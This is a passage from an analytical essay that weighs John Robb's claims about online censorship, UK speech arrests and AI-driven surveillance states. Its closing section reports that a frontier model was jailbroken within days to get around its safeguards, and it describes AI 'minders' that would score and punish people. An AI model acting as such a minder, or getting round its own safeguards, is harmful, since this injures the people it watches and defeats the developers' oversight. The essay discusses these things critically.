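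There is also a good case for moderation. The January removals followed a violent attack on Congress, and the companies had reason to fear another. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024) reports that, among more than 500,000 active users, misinformation circulated less after Twitter removed 70,000 accounts. The evidence on lasting effects is weaker. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such removals work, partly because banned users may move to more radical sites.

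Robb's own theory gives another reason to moderate. If he is right that networked tribalism leads to political killings, companies that let networked tribes grow unchecked are also taking a serious risk. He prefers to give users legal rights over their data and access to platforms, but those rights would not by themselves stop a tribe from calling for violence.

### The fine on X

Robb writes that the EU fined X $140 million to force it to open its data, so that officials could prove it had broken European speech rules and fine it again. The amount is right, as the European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, writes that the case partly concerned X's paid blue checkmark, which the Commission said deceived users and exposed them to scams. The Commission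 also found that X's public archive of advertisements was unreliable.

Robb mentions only the remaining charge, that X had obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 90 working days to correct the problems with advertising and research data, and 60 to say what it would do about the checkmark. The Commission did not fine X for leaving any opinion online. Robb's suspicion about the next step is reasonable, since regulators could use researchers' findings in a later case about content. But he presents his guess about the regulators' motive as the purpose of the fine.

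### British arrests

Robb's figure of 30 arrests a day is roughly correct, but he gives it as an example of EU policy, and Britain left the EU in 2020. The figure probably comes from *The Times*, which counted 12,183 arrests in 2023, or about 33 a day, up from 7,734 in 2019, according to the Free Speech Union. The group also cites a *Daily Mail* count that fell to 9,700 in 2024, or about 27 a day. There is no official total to check these against, and Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that his department does not collect one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Communication Offence Arrests* (2025).

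The fullest count is in *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026), a report for which the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch requested records from every police force. It found at least 62,199 arrests between 2021 and 2025, about 34 a day. Over the same period, police charged 18,520 people, and courts in England and Wales convicted 12,292, fewer than seven a day.

"Offensive speech" is too narrow a description of these cases, because the laws also cover menacing messages, repeated harassment and harmful falsehoods. A police spokeswoman quoted in Daryo's *Police make 30 arrests a day for offensive online messages* (2025) said the laws apply to "any form of communication", and some of those arrested were also suspects in related crimes. Hanson pointed out that many cases involve a victim of vile abuse. Nobody has published how many of the arrests were for opinions alone.

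Some arrests plainly should not have happened. In 2010 Paul Chambers joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport whose closure had disrupted his travel plans. A court convicted him, he lost his job, and the High Court did not quash the conviction until 2012. Britain's appeals process works, but an arrest can do lasting damage before an appeal succeeds.

The figures fit poorly with Robb's picture of a state enforcing one orthodoxy. Over the five years, police in Cumbria made 25.7 arrests per 10,000 residents, while those in Staffordshire made 0.6. This 43-fold difference suggests that arrests depend more on vague laws and local habits than on central direction. The targets also vary. Big Brother Watch found that London's police used new powers to search protesters without suspicion mostly at one pro-Palestinian demonstration, whereas Robb considers nationalists the state's main target.

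Robb's concern about Britain still has serious support. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that recent protest laws had led to arbitrary arrests and undue restrictions. Big Brother Watch found that the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law meant largely to protect children, had led platforms to demand proof of age for discussions of the Gaza war and 1970s punk bands. It likened the logic of proposals to restrict virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to that of China's Great Firewall. But Nadine Dorries, who took the Act through the House of Commons as a minister, wrote the foreword to Big Brother Watch's report and called for an independent review. Critics can campaign against these laws and may change them, which is much harder for critics of the Chinese system.

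### Robb's forecasts

Robb's early political forecasts were mixed. In 2019 he saw that activists wanted Twitter to delete Trump's account, and Twitter did so 15 months later. In the same interview he said the Resistance was pushing aside moderate Democrats such as Joe Biden, who went on to win the nomination and the presidency.

Robb's 2021 prediction that there would be no backlash was wrong. Florida and Texas passed laws restricting platform moderation that year, and Musk's purchase of Twitter changed the largest political platform much more than those laws did. Robb could fairly answer that Congress never gave users the digital rights he wanted. But he had warned that without those rights the United States would have only one political party, and in 2024, with no such rights in place, the Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

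Robb did better with the 2026 midterms, forecasting in December 2025 that they would be harsh for the Republicans because Trump's online movement was splitting. Democrats won both chambers in November (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*), with 54 or more Senate seats and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). A president's party nearly always loses House seats at a midterm, so predicting losses was fairly safe, but Robb was right that they would be heavy. His explanation is less certain, since Mesa credits Trump's erratic leadership and strong Democratic candidates.

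Robb expects the Republicans to lose badly again in 2028 and the Blue Network to treat its large victory as a mandate to resume the march towards the Long Night. But the 2026 winners do not look much like a single network. They include at least five democratic socialists as well as moderates who won Senate seats in states Trump had carried, and Mesa expects the two wings to fight over the Democratic Party's direction.

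Robb's most specific forecast is that in 2029 a Democratic government will use regulation of Tesla and SpaceX to make Musk give up control of X, and that the network will then quickly make any new owner comply. If officials delayed a rocket licence to change what X allows people to post, they would be doing what Robb says China does to its companies, which would make his comparison much stronger. They would also risk a lawsuit under the *Vullo* ruling. The same test should apply to Republicans. In September 2025 Trump's broadcasting regulator threatened ABC's stations over a comedian's remarks about the killing of Charlie Kirk, and ABC took the show off the air for several days.

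## How does Robb think AI would automate control, and what could stop it?

Robb saw AI as a means of control well before chatbots became popular. In 2019 he said on The Jim Rutt Show that AI was poor at matching human intelligence, and that there was little point in trying to match it because the world already wasted most of its seven billion minds. He thought AI would do best at managing the connections between people, and he called such systems social AI.

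### Social AI

Robb's main example was Facebook, whose software chose what users saw of one another. He reasoned that connections matter more than individuals in a complex system, so whoever controlled the connections would have enormous power. He expected one social AI from China and another from the rest of the world, and he predicted that the struggle over their goals would be the biggest fight ever. In America, the Resistance wanted to write its values into these systems, while the Insurgency wanted them to have no influence.

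Rutt's answer was competition. He thought 100,000 to a million people with strong shared values could start a rival network. Robb doubted that a newcomer could get enough data to train a good AI.

Robb also saw a hopeful use for social AI in Bruce Sterling's short story "Maneki Neko". In the story, software tells people what to give one another, such as a coffee for a stranger who is having a bad day, and later rewards the givers with gifts. He therefore objected to the values such systems might enforce, rather than to social AI itself.

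Robb soon changed his mind about AI's abilities. In *Networked Tribalism, AI, and Asteroids* (2024), a December 2023 interview for The Great Simplification, he expected people to use AI to reach almost every product and service. He warned that it would persuade people as well as scold them. By June 2026 he was writing that the best models could do about 16 hours of work without supervision. This made his worry about values more serious, because an AI tutor can influence a child more than a news feed can.

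### The Long Night

In October 2021 Robb told OODA Loop that technology companies had built a "surveillance state in a box". He imagined AI systems that could follow a billion people's conversations at once and act on what they found. A government, he said, might use a long climate emergency to justify controls on driving, electricity and shopping, and disconnect anyone who objected. He compared the result to a feudal dark age.

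In December 2025, Robb added that a dominant political movement would champion the Long Night. He expects the resulting "sameness of thought" to eventually make society fail, because society would lose touch with reality and silence the people who could correct it.

On the podcast Trust Revolution in early 2026, Robb said that well-connected people are looting the hollow state and will want such a system to silence their critics. He expects others to want it too, because AI will destroy jobs and frightened people will give up some freedom of speech in exchange for order. Once the system is running, he says, it will stop all attempts at reform before they start.

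Robb calls the machinery "surveillance-state-as-a-service", and he expects it to develop in three stages:

- **Censorship:** AI analyses every conversation and image on every network, and soon does so in real time for a whole population.
- **Approved AI:** developers train AI systems to hold orthodox views and to discourage or block unauthorized conversations.
- **Minders:** an AI monitors each person, predicts their behaviour, scores their threat level and their deviation from approved norms, and punishes them. The punishments range from lost job opportunities and public services to police action.

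Only the minders resemble the popular picture of social credit. A government could censor speech and control chatbots without giving anyone a score.

### The East German comparison

Robb compares this system with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He says AI would be far more intrusive and far cheaper, since it needs no buildings full of bureaucrats and no paid informers.

BStU, the archive that holds the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in 1988. East Germany had about 16 million people, according to DW. That gives one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one for every 57 if unofficial collaborators are included.

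A country of 330 million with the same ratios would need 1.9 million full-time employees and 3.9 million informers. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025) gives a much higher ratio, one agent for every 6.5 citizens, by including part-time spies. The lower figures are safer, because Weber's ratio would mean about 2.5 million agents in East Germany, while a historian cited by DW says 620,000 people worked undercover for the Stasi during its whole existence.

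Even these 5.8 million people could not listen to everyone. If each resident talked or wrote for two hours a day, and each officer could review eight hours of material a day, the country would need more than 80 million officers. Weber points out that the Stasi had to choose its targets because its machines could record a conversation, but an officer had to make sense of the tape. AI can transcribe and sort recordings by itself, so a small staff can watch many more people.

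The AI's mistakes would bring back some of the work it saved. Suppose an AI checks all 330 million people every day, looking for 33,000 opponents, and judges 99 percent of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the opponents but also flag about 3.3 million innocent people. If an officer needed a day to investigate each case, the state would need over 3.3 million officers, more than the full-time staff of the enlarged Stasi. These numbers are also only an illustration, but any search of a whole population for a rare kind of person has this problem.

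A ruthless government could punish everyone the AI flagged without investigating. This would take few resources, but people could no longer be sure that obedience would keep them safe. The threat of punishment might still frighten them into silence. Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier warn that AI surveillance could have this effect on democratic societies, according to Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026).

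The Stasi's end is also evidence against Robb's claim that nobody could undo the Long Night. Its files did not stop civil-rights activists from occupying its offices, beginning in December 1989, or a crowd from storming its Berlin headquarters the next month. An automated system would depend less on loyal informers, but a government would still need people willing to make arrests.

### What governments already do

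China already automates much of its censorship. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how the Chinese state uses AI to control its population. The OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) lists systems that censor online content, track users and help recommend criminal sentences. In November 2025, the Communist Party's Politburo embraced AI as a tool for governing the internet, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

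Robb's forecast goes much further and covers every private message, phone call and image. AI can analyse any one of these, but no government is known to do this for a whole population. A government would need access to every network, and end-to-end encryption hides many messages even from the companies that carry them.

Chinese AI models already refuse some political conversations. *The party's AI* tested models with 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls in several layers of the systems, so removing one filter might not remove the censorship.

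Western developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and Robb describes the contest over the models' values as a fight about alignment. AI researchers usually use that word for making a system act as intended. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is aligned in that sense, but its refusal doesn't dictate anyone's beliefs. Developers still have to decide how their models treat disputed questions, and a child with an AI tutor may not notice what the developer left out. Some of the ASPI researchers share part of Robb's concern, arguing in The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* that AI safety should include protection from governments.

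Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked Robb whether parents could order a tutor that taught only what science had demonstrated. Robb didn't think so, but said open-source models would let families keep some control over how they raised their children. Such models are also an obstacle to his forecast, because a government that wanted every AI to share one orthodoxy would have to stop people from running models they had already downloaded.

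The minders are still mostly a forecast. Chinese authorities use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods, according to a news report on the ASPI study that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Chinese cities also have "city brains", which combine many data streams to track activity across the city, and Weber thinks police may use them to stop protests before they start. These systems watch crowds or people already in custody. The police risk scores in Xinjiang are closer to Robb's idea, but Weber writes that officials in authoritarian states still make most public security decisions themselves.

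AI's ability to predict individuals is improving. In 2023 Robb said a model trained on 20 years of his writing could produce essays in his voice on subjects he had not covered. Hagens objected that his own online work left out most of his private life, and Robb replied that networks would collect more as they became more intrusive. Most people publish far less than Robb, so a minder would have to rely on data such as location, purchases and camera footage. China's digital currency could supply some of this data, since Weber says it would let the state monitor users and control what they buy.

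### Is political will the only thing missing?

Robb told Trust Revolution that companies had already built everything a surveillance state needs. According to the episode notes, starting one would take only "the political will or the political mistake".

There is good evidence that many of the parts exist in the United States. At the 2021 hearing where Robb testified, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that data brokers bought people's browsing histories, guessed their income and religion, and sold such information to governments. Until 2018, Facebook and the broker Acxiom combined their records of what people did online and offline, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Data, Big Questions* (2024). Many American cities also use cameras that read licence plates. In *July 2026 Archives*, Schneier (2026) passes on a warning that Denver's switch from Flock's cameras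 to Axon's may do little for privacy, because Axon's also collect far more than plate numbers.

Joining these parts would still be hard. Hundreds of companies and agencies hold the records in different formats, and a bad match could put one person's conduct in another's file. Even China's agencies, which all answer to one party, share too little data.

The law is another obstacle to automated control, though governments can change it. In 2019 Robb said that American agencies face many more restrictions on surveillance at home than abroad. He feared that a few attacks by white nationalists would persuade Congress to lift them. Officials might then monitor about 33 million people, the 10 percent of Americans who, by estimates he cited, gave the cause some tacit support. In Europe, where he says the Long Night is advancing, the EU's AI Act has banned harmful forms of social scoring since February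 2025.

Robb also told Trust Revolution that Britain jails about 12,000 people a year for what they say online, but that is roughly the number of arrests, not prison sentences. The difference matters for his forecast because AI could quickly multiply accusations, but a court would still need evidence for each one. The minders he predicts would be most dangerous where punishment needs no court, such as when an employer rejects an applicant or a platform hides a post.

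A company can also refuse to take part, though its refusal may not achieve much if a competitor accepts the work. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration declared the AI developer Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the administration did this because Anthropic would not let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for some autonomous weapons. This supports Robb's fear that officials will punish companies to get the tools they want, although he expects the danger to come from the Blue Network and these officials were Republicans.

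### Digital rights and data ownership

In 2021 Robb thought new rights could prevent the Long Night. His written testimony proposed rules on what people may say online and when a platform may ban them or secretly hide their posts, according to a summary in The Sociable's *Corporations act like feudal lords over big data* (2021). Platforms would also have to notify users quickly of any action and resolve disputes. These rules would address the unexplained bans he worried about.

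He also wanted people to own their data. He compared technology companies to feudal lords who farm their users, and argued that ordinary Americans had grown rich because they could own land. Under his plan, people would move their data from the platforms into a kind of bank, pool it with other people's and license it to AI developers. A broker would have a legal duty to act in their interest, as a financial adviser does.

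The payments would probably be small. Klobuchar said Facebook had earned $51.58 in advertising per American and Canadian user in one quarter, and Robb agreed that users would not get the full amount. Even the full amount would be about $206 a year. Robb expected data to become more valuable once many companies could use it, but its value would have to grow enormously to do for people what farmland did.

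The plan could also make surveillance easier. A bank holding all of a person's data would have what an AI minder needs, and a government could seize it or order the broker to open it. Robb even told OODA Loop that he would accept an identity check based on every service he used, as long as people could trust it.

Other remedies would avoid this risk. Charlotte Slaiman of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the same hearing that platforms should have to let their users communicate with people on rival services, so that someone banned from Facebook could still reach friends there. Klobuchar noted that when Apple asked its customers whether apps could track them, more than 75 percent said no. Robb criticized European privacy law for treating data as something to destroy. But the European approach may protect people from the Long Night better than his own does, because a surveillance state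 cannot use data that nobody collects.

### Encryption, Bitcoin and personal AI

By 2026 Robb thought the United States had missed its chance to establish data ownership. He recalled senators laughing at the idea of AI when he testified, although the official record shows Senator Klobuchar discussing AI in her opening statement, before he spoke.

Trust Revolution asked Robb whether Bitcoin, encrypted messages or Nostr, a decentralized social network protocol, could protect people from AI surveillance by a state. He doubted that most of them would help much. They do have limits, because encrypting a message does not hide its sender from a street camera. Quantum computers may also break today's encryption, and Weber urges activists to adopt new encryption methods that can resist such attacks.

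But encryption makes mass surveillance harder, because the authorities have to break into phones one at a time. In Zambia, according to Weber, officials could not get into opposition figures' phones until engineers from China's Huawei helped them. Encryption did not protect those politicians, but if every phone took that much work, a government would again have to choose its targets.

Robb's main advice in 2026 was to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their owner, and keep control of what they learn. He would run his own agents in a separate account so that no company could use his knowledge to compete with him. This is sensible economic advice, but it offers little protection from a government, because the company that hosts the account could still close it or hand over its contents. An AI on a person's own computer would be safer, but it couldn't stop an employer or the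 police from using a different AI to judge that person.

### Limits on frontier models

Robb's advice also depends on whether people can get capable AI. In a June 2026 post, "Locking Down Autonomy", he argued that limits on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, have more to do with protecting incumbent elites than with security.

By his account, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The US government concluded that both could find and exploit software flaws on their own, though Fable 5 would do so only after a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards. The government barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic responded by shutting off all access. By the end of June, 100 vetted companies and organizations had regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5.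 All users of Fable 5 would have to submit identification.

Robb says the heads of AI companies have exaggerated the danger of AI so that the government will limit competition, particularly from open-source models. He considers the stakes high because the best programmers already supervise three to five AI agents at once and often claim to be at least ten times as productive. He expects people with early access to learn faster than everyone else, and the gap to grow.

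In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier partly agrees. He calls Anthropic's April announcement of the first Mythos model "obviously self-serving" and notes that a British group found that a publicly available OpenAI model was just as powerful. If so, restricting one company's model would do little to stop attackers.

But Schneier also reports that organizations with early access to Mythos used it to find and fix many flaws in their own software. The best argument for temporary limits is that they let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The jailbreak of Fable 5 within days suggests that safeguards alone would not have given defenders that time. The June restrictions also cut Anthropic off from its own customers, which is odd for a policy meant to protect incumbents.

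Robb's concern about access is stronger for identity checks and restrictions on open models. Identity checks could help investigators trace an attacker, but they could also attach a name to everything a person asks an AI. If the government also restricted open models, people would find it much harder to run the personal AI that Robb recommends.
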